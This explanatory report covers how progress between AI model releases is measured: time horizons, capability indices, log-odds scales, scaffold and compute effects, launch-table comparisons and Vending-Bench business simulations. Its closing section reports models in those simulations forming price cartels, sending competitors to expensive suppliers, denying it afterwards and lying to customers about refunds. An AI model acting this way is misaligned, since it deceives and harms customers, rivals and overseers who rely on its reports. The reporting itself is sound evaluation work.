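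Measurements of a single release are much less precise than the trend across releases. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers nearly four doublings, or over a year of progress at the current rate. Time horizons can therefore show that late-2026 models are far ahead of early-2025 ones, but often can't show which of two neighbouring releases is better.

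The long-run trend doesn't seem to depend much on the exact choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the task set in January and recalculated the trend, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulty only from which models succeeded and which failed, then converted difficulty into human time, and found a doubling about every six months. This evidence is only partly independent, because the conversion used METR's tasks and human times.

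METR also chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it to remove spurious failures. The trend therefore measures what each new model can do with a suitable scaffold, and some of the rise may come from better scaffolds.

A larger limitation for economically valuable work in general is that METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across valuable kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects weren't harder for models. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than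 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. In the "crashing waves" pattern, success falls steeply as tasks get longer. A new model then succeeds nearly always on tasks in a range of lengths where earlier models nearly always failed, and barely improves on the rest. In the "rising tides" pattern, success depends little on task length, and each new model does somewhat better on all tasks.

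The difference lies in *β*, the effect of task length, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at −0.27 for their own data and −1.08 for METR's original data. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, it would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long under the first estimate and 34% under the second.

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Fitting a separate curve to each model didn't produce steep slopes either. They think the most likely reason is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while the MIT tasks are more open-ended.

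Subject matter alone can't be the reason, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT data is −0.29, almost the same as for all occupations. The task format may matter more. A market analysis can take days because someone has to collect the data, but the MIT examples already include it.

Recent figures from OpenAI fit this explanation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. In March, they succeeded on 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the length halved the odds of success. In October, the rates were 46% and 35%, so doubling the length cut the odds by about 37%. In the MIT data, it cuts them by only 8%. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according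 to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures. Still, length had a far stronger effect on these tasks, which people actually needed done, than on those in the MIT study.

If this is right, almost any sample of written assignments with a complete brief will show a similar gain from one release to the next. For long chains of technical work, the gain will depend heavily on whether the testers chose tasks near the limit of what the older model could do.

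OpenAI's figures also suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's 27 hours. If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's research is probably two or three hours. Naam uses this kind of data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in messy real work, and that the gap is growing.

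### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from 39 existing benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of running one large set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this number predicts a model's individual benchmark scores well. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so the index can compare old releases, tested on benchmarks that are now too easy, with new ones tested on harder benchmarks.

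Liu and colleagues use a standard formula for this kind of problem, from the theory behind school examinations:

log-odds of success = *a* × (*θ* − *b*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the task's difficulty, and *a* how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. Fitting the formula to many results at once puts all the models and tasks on one scale, but the size and starting point of a unit on that scale are arbitrary.

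Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives a slightly faster rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

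One number can summarize so many benchmarks because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. When Epoch AI analyzed the raw scores, a single dimension of general ability explained about half of the variation. A second dimension explained much less of it, and distinguished models that were good at operating software but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. Claude models had the five highest scores on this dimension, so the author called it "Claudiness".

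The general dimension may reflect one underlying ability that helps with everything, in which case a higher index should mean better work even in jobs nobody has tested. Or developers may be training separately for each skill customers want, and the scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, since it matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If that explanation is correct, a release with a higher index may be no better at a job its developer has ignored.

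The index is also relative, like an Elo rating, so it doesn't measure whether the work is good enough for an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

### How the scale changes the trend

GPT-5.2's win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 32 points above GPT-5's (70.9% against 38.8%). On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 was less than 12 points above Opus 4.6 (15.8% against 4.17%). The gain on GDPval looks nearly three times as large, but in odds it is slightly smaller:

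- GDPval: from 0.388/0.612 = 0.63 to 0.709/0.291 = 2.44, a factor of about 3.8
- Remote Labor Index: from 0.0417/0.9583 = 0.0435 to 0.158/0.842 = 0.188, a factor of about 4.3

A success rate changes slowly near 0% and 100% because few tasks are then close to the border between failure and success. Converting the rate to log-odds corrects for this if success follows a logistic curve. The conversion doesn't remove confounds, and in both of these examples the set-up changed along with the model.

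Progress can also appear to accelerate on one scale but not on another. Fable 5.2 later scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This meant the top Claude score rose by 12 percentage points in about five months and then by 25 in about four, which looks like rapid acceleration. Expressed as odds, the score grew by factors of 4.3 and 3.7 over the same periods, which is a nearly constant monthly rate.

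GDPval is a harder case. The linear trend in percentage points broke down after GPT-5, but switching to odds does not produce a steady trend either:

| OpenAI releases | Time between them | Points gained per month | Monthly growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 15 months | 1.8 | 10% |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 4 months | 8.0 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 12 weeks | 4.4 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 7 weeks | 1.2 | 9% |

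Progress sped up in late 2025 and slowed in spring 2026, in both points and log-odds. The last step was clearly the slowest in points, but in log-odds it was about as fast as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The last gain was within the margin of error, so both rates are uncertain. Ordinary log-odds also understate progress near the top if disagreement among graders keeps the real maximum below 100%.

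The measured rate of progress depends on the choice of models as well as the choice of scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have gained points on the Epoch index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate includes models that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the rate hasn't changed apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos, a powerful model from spring 2026. Customers who can buy only the public models may therefore see no acceleration.

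The jump at Mythos stood out on METR's chart, but Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index. Marcus also objects that METR's standard of succeeding half the time is low. METR publishes horizons for 80% success as well, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

Doubling times can be the most misleading of these figures, because they also depend on how much task length affects success. When length hardly affects success, a tiny improvement is enough to reach the same success rate on tasks twice as long. In the MIT study, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, against METR's 3.6, but this does not show that ordinary written work is improving faster than software. Mertens and colleagues found that the odds of success grew by a factor of 1.4 a year.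 On METR's tasks, success falls more steeply with length, and at that slope the same growth in odds would double the task length only about every 11 months. If that slope still holds for METR's newer tasks, a doubling every 3.6 months means that the odds there grow about threefold a year. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

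## How prompts, tools and computing budgets change the comparison

Better scaffolds may explain some of the growth in METR's time horizons, and developers also tend to update their own scaffolds when they release a model. To separate the two kinds of improvement, testers have to run both models in both scaffolds. The scores in this example are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
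| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 48 | 65 |

A developer who compares the old model in the old scaffold with the new model in the new one will publish a gain of 25 points. But the new model is 8 points better than the old one when both use the old scaffold, and 15 points better when both use the new one. The 7-point difference between those gains is an interaction between model and scaffold, which arises because the new scaffold helps the new model by 17 points and the old model by only 10.

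Write *S*(model, scaffold) for a score, with *O* and *N* for the old and new models and *o* and *n* for the old and new scaffolds. Then the published gain is

*S*(*N*, *n*) − *S*(*O*, *o*) = *M* + *C* + *I*

where

- *M* = *S*(*N*, *o*) − *S*(*O*, *o*) is the effect of the model in the old scaffold
- *C* = *S*(*O*, *n*) − *S*(*O*, *o*) is the effect of the scaffold on the old model
- *I* = *S*(*N*, *n*) − *S*(*N*, *o*) − *S*(*O*, *n*) + *S*(*O*, *o*) is the interaction

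In the example, the 25-point gain is made up of 8 points from the model (*M*), 10 from the scaffold and 7 from the interaction (*I*). Whether the interaction counts as part of the model's improvement depends on which scaffold the user has. A customer who can already use the new scaffold with the old model gains 15 points by switching models (*M* + *I*). A company that runs models in its own software, which works like the old scaffold, gains 8.

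The formula also applies to changes in prompt, reasoning effort or budget. The interaction can be negative too. For example, a scaffold with an instruction to check the work will barely improve the results of a new model that already does so.

Developers often publish only the combined effect of a new model and new tools. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, its coding agent, to make computer use faster. It reported that Astra in the updated Codex finished web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol in the previous version. A customer deciding whether to pay for Astra would also want to know how fast Sol is in the updated Codex.

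### A better prompt for the same model

GPT-5 lost many of its GDPval comparisons because of obvious formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt to prevent them. They instructed the model to convert every document and slide to an image, check each image for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any problems before submitting. They also banned unusual characters and limited the covering message to four sentences. None of these instructions is specific to a task or occupation.

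With a different prompt, GPT-5 looked at its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The model's win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers attribute that gain to the prompt, although they also improved the scaffold by letting it download material from the web and having a GPT-5 judge choose the best of four attempts.

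o3 and GPT-5 also did better as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high. The page of instructions improved GPT-5's results nearly as much as raising its reasoning effort from low to high. Both improvements are larger than the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

A later release that inspects its files without being asked would gain less from this prompt than GPT-5 did, so its lead over GPT-5 would be larger in a test without the prompt. That test is more relevant to people who type a request with no further instructions, while a test with the prompt is more relevant to companies that have already written careful instructions.

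### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold while keeping the questions the same. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant. They require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short answer that a program can check. Starace tested three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, in which the model alternates between thinking and using tools
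- **Planner-actor-rater**, in which the model plays three roles: one plans, one does the work, and one reviews the answer and can send it back
- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a full plan without using tools and then carries it out in response to a fresh prompt

Five models each attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times in every scaffold, with extended reasoning turned off. The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding runs that ended in a technical error.

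| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest effect in Starace's summary is 28 points, for Opus 4.7 between ReAct and planner-actor-rater. (The table implies 29, because Starace's figure leaves out only one type of error.) But about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds crashed, mostly because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The questions that caused crashes may also have been harder than average, in which case leaving them out inflates the planning scaffolds' scores. ReAct also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had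 no text editor, so the 28 points include the effect of different tools.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the last two columns give a cleaner comparison. Switching between them changed Sonnet's and Opus's scores by less than 3 points. It raised GPT-5.5's by 4 and Gemini's by 11, and it cut Haiku's by more than 27.

These scaffolds also change which model scores higher. Opus leads Gemini by 9.7 points with planner-actor-rater and trails it by 3.6 with planner-then-executor. If one tester published Opus's result with the first scaffold and another published Gemini's with the second, Gemini would appear to be 1.1 points ahead. By the formula above, that lead is the sum of a model effect of −9.7, a scaffold effect of −2.5 and an interaction of +13.3. The reversal depends on leaving out the crashed runs, because Gemini leads in both scaffolds if they count as failures.

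Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. This was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. These models are different sizes from one family, not successive releases, but the results suggest that scaffold effects may stay large as models improve if testers keep moving to harder tasks.

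### Scaffold effects on other benchmarks

By January 2026, Epoch AI had found that the choice of scaffold affected results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified more than any other setup choice. Switching scaffolds changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model.

The way testers connect to a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer service benchmark. Epoch AI found that companies hosting open-weight models served the newest ones noticeably worse than established ones, with more errors and cut-off answers. These problems make a new release look worse than it is, especially in the first days after launch, when interest in its scores is greatest.

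In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues from MIT looked for scaffold effects in existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so switching scaffolds in those cases would save as much as two years of algorithmic progress.

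After allowing for price and benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found the opposite. The two analyses measure different things, and the scaffolds on the leaderboard probably vary much more than those in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialised scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their own benchmarks to work well elsewhere.

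The effect on rankings varied by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order of the models was mostly the same in both scaffolds. On GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the models were shuffled at random, so the ranking in one scaffold was almost useless for predicting the ranking in the other.

Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may train the models inside that scaffold and adjust the scaffold to the models, but they can't confirm this with their data. If so, each new Claude release could gain more in Claude Code than in third-party scaffolds, a positive interaction between model and scaffold. Their data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds have been improving.

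### Equal computing budgets

A model can also score higher because it had more computation to work with. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) removed this confound by giving six models the same simple scaffold, prompts and token limits. The researchers, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested three generations from each of two families: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The main benchmarks covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and the researchers added cybersecurity results from a similar test of ten models.

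The limits were far above what testers normally allow, and old parts of the conversation were summarised when it got too long for the model. A model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. In half of the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition.

The researchers divided the difference between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve at all (in at least two attempts), how reliably it solves those tasks, and how many tokens it needs.

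| Benchmark | More tasks solved | More reliable | Fewer output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Yes | Yes | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | Yes | Yes | No clear change |
| HealthBench (medicine) | Yes | No clear change | Yes |

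Newer generations solved more tasks on all six benchmarks. Every generation had the same budget and scaffold, so these can't explain the improvement. This is some of the best evidence that successive releases differ in ability. But most of the benchmarks are exams or technical challenges with answers that a program can check, so the study is less informative about work such as legal memos or slide decks.

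The study also measured what models gain when testers raise the usual limits.

| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

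The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens earlier, while most of the later ones could still benefit from more. Giving every model the same small budget can therefore hide some of a new release's advantage.

Extra attempts have the opposite effect. When the researchers split the same total budget into ten tries and counted a task as solved if any try succeeded, the older models generally benefited more. The newer ones had less to gain because they often succeeded the first time. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models, but a test allowing one attempt may therefore show a larger gap between releases than a test allowing ten.

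Counting the best of many submissions also overstates how useful a model would be at work, because a client who gets ten versions of a contract has to work out which one is right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

Two models can use the same number of tokens but cost different amounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 75% more per task at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's tests. Astra therefore seems to use roughly 30% fewer tokens per task. A test with equal token budgets would allow 2.5 times as much spending on Astra as on Sol. Both models score about 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so customers pay 75% more with Astra for about the same score.

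The comparison changes again when time is taken into account. OpenAI estimates that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. For a customer who cares about speed, Astra is clearly better on such tasks, even if it costs more per task.

### Reading a launch table

GPT-6 Astra's launch table has dozens of rows, and the footnotes show that many of them don't compare models under the same conditions.

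| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Compared with | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 47.5% | Astra had an added message about how to write code |
| BenchCAD | 95.9% | Claude Fable 5.1: 84.3% | Claude's score comes from a modified test |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | Claude Fable 5: 87.3% | Claude's score comes from Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | 39.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 5.5% | A limit of 300 turns held Sol back |
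| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | Astra ran in OpenAI's own scaffold |

The message added on FrontierCode, a coding test, instructs the model to avoid unnecessary files, reuse existing code and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it resembles part of Astra's usual instructions in Codex and that nobody optimised it for the test, so the result fairly reflects what Codex users get. But OpenAI mentions the message only for Astra, and it could explain much of Astra's 5.8-point lead over Sol or very little of it. GDPval's prompt raised GPT-5's score by 5 points. Running Sol with the same message would show how much of the lead remains.

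For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI used Claude scores from a version of the test with three modifications, which Anthropic describes in its report on Fable 5.1. Anthropic also modified the tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, but OpenAI reported Claude's scores there under the official settings. The OSWorld comparison is therefore better, even though both comparisons appear in the same table.

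ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and its turn limit made Sol look weaker than it is. Sol scored 11.5% with settings that let it run into fewer limits. Astra still scored more than three times as high, rather than the seven times implied by the main table.

OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting. This shows what the model can do at its best, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model is equally good at six effort settings and each score has a standard deviation of about two points due to chance. The highest of the six will then be about 2.5 points above the model's true level on average, compared with about 1.1 points for the higher of two. If a developer tests its new model at six settings and its old one at two, the new model gains about 1.4 points on the old one from the selection alone, which is as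 large as Astra's lead over Sol on several rows of the table.

OpenAI also changed some of the figures after publishing them on 3 September, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The Next Web's summary lists five changes. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the scaffold, the run and the exact version of the model. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any later revisions. Gaps of two or three points in such a table mean little, because a rival's score moved by almost ten points within days while the model stayed the same.

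### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The clearest published case of a scaffold changing the size of the gap between two releases comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The games don't test paid work, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which made them, says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. OpenAI described two problems with the scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise old material rather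 than deleting it. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra both ways on non-public games. It reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls the scaffold with OpenAI's settings the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
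|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort matters a great deal in the standard scaffold and hardly at all in the adapter. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both, perhaps because a model that reasons more per move needs fewer moves. A run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 in the standard scaffold and $17,000 in the adapter, compared with about $50,000 and $23,000 with reasoning turned off.

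OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold, so the model accounts for 55 of those points and the change of scaffold for the other 37. Splitting the 37 points further requires Sol's score on the same games in the Provider Adapter, which is missing. The public games, where the adapter tripled Sol's score by adding 25 points, allow a rough estimate. Sol would reach about 22% if the adapter raised its score by the same proportion, or about 33% if it added the same number of points. Astra's lead in the adapter would then be between 67 and 78 points, compared with 55 in the standard scaffold.

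Astra is therefore much better than Sol at these games in either scaffold, though the mismatched comparison exaggerated the gap. Most releases bring far smaller gains, and a similar mismatch could account for the entire difference.

Astra may also have had a larger budget than Sol. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000. Every Astra run cost more than that, but Sol's runs may have been held to the limit.

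### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Testers who use one scaffold for every model want to know which model is better under the same conditions. ARC Prize defended its standard scaffold to The Decoder, saying that avoiding provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. GDPval-AA also uses a common scaffold. Others can repeat such tests more easily, since the scaffold can be simple and public.

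The main objection is that the same scaffold can favour one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions that don't occur in ChatGPT or Codex. A model that writes good notes for itself will be affected less. Scores then partly reflect how well a model works in an unfamiliar set-up, which matters to a company with its own software but much less to a ChatGPT subscriber. A common scaffold can also become outdated and may suit each new release less well, but if testers update it, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones.

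The alternative is to run each model in its best scaffold, usually its developer's own product, as the Center for AI Safety now does for the Remote Labor Index. This shows what the best available system can do, but the result depends on how hard people worked on each scaffold. Epoch AI warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test. Effort is also rarely equal. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and less on the others. If testers put the most work into the newest release, the trend will look steeper than it is.

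A scaffold can contain much of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game in a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies less to settings that a developer uses for all its customers, such as keeping the model's reasoning, because they contain no knowledge of the games. Astra's score in the Provider Adapter also comes from games that aren't public.

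Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing scaffolds to suit the purpose of the test. To predict how models will perform in use, testers should run every model with the scaffold that people will use. To find the limits of what AI can do, they should try several scaffolds and report the best result, although that score will be slightly too high, like the highest score across effort settings. McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress over time by comparing model generations at equal budgets, over a wide range of budgets. ARC Prize now reports results from its two scaffolds separately and labels each result.

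For two successive releases, running both models in both scaffolds is more informative than either policy. This requires only two extra sets of runs, the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one. When a program grades the work, the extra cost is mostly computing. With GDPval's human graders, each extra set would require another 1,980 verdicts, so testers who can afford only one extra set should run the old model in the new scaffold. That set shows how much a customer who already has the new scaffold would gain by changing the model.

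## Simulated and real businesses run by successive models

Two models given the same scaffold and budget can still behave differently. This matters little when a task has one right answer, but in an open-ended task such as running a business, profits depend on conduct as well as skill. For example, one model may make up a competing quote to get a discount while another won't.

### A simulated year with one vending machine

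Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco, published its first vending machine simulation in February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

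Honest suppliers bargain hard, and dishonest ones quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers email to demand refunds. The model is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance and that only the final balance counts, so it gets no credit for turning down a profitable lie.

The score is the average final balance over five runs, each taking 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515, about a quarter of that, so the benchmark is far from saturated.

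Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location. The models can email each other, trade and agree on prices, but each is scored on its own balance.

### The scores by release

The table shows how Claude models did when they played alone. The figures come from Andon Labs' leaderboard, its posts *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

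| Release, oldest first | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 at max effort, $7,971 at high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 at max effort, $5,787 at high |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

Results for successive Opus models rose twice, fell, rose again and fell again. Other developers' models improved more steadily. GPT-5.5 made $7,524, GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428. Grok 4.3 made $35, Grok 4.5 $3,887, Grok 4.6 $9,047 and Grok 4.7 $10,537.

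The $245 difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 is too small to interpret, because the leaderboard gives margins of $1,181 either way for Opus 4.7 and $2,094 for Opus 5. The $2,919 rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is about 1.6 standard errors if the margins are standard errors of the averages, or about 3.6 if they are standard deviations of single runs. The fall of almost $8,000 from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at max effort is much larger than any of these margins.

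Andon Labs' trend line rises by $822 a month and fits very well, but it includes only models that set a record when they came out. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 set no records, so even very poor results from them could not have lowered the line. The line measures how fast the best available result is rising. A customer who upgrades with every release could see much less steady improvement.

General ability does not predict these scores well either. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, but did much worse than Opus 4.7 at selling drinks. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks, but here Opus 5.5 made 70% more money.

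### Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less

Andon Labs found a pattern of ruthless business conduct in its Vending-Bench tests of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel in the Arena, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Andon Labs also caught models lying to customers about having paid refunds.

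Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, the testers reported that it still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. They found no instance of the other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. It also made far less money, for reasons that Andon Labs associates with much weaker models:

- It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership".
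- It bargained badly. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.
- It often left the machine mostly empty.
- In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors' and kept the price there after sales stopped, citing "premium positioning".
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in training. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this made the new model more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

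This account is plausible, and Anthropic knows best what it changed. But the two releases also differ in other ways, and the account combines several possible causes of the lower profits. Opus 4.8 may have been less able, more scrupulous or easier to manipulate.

### Less able, more scrupulous or easier to fool

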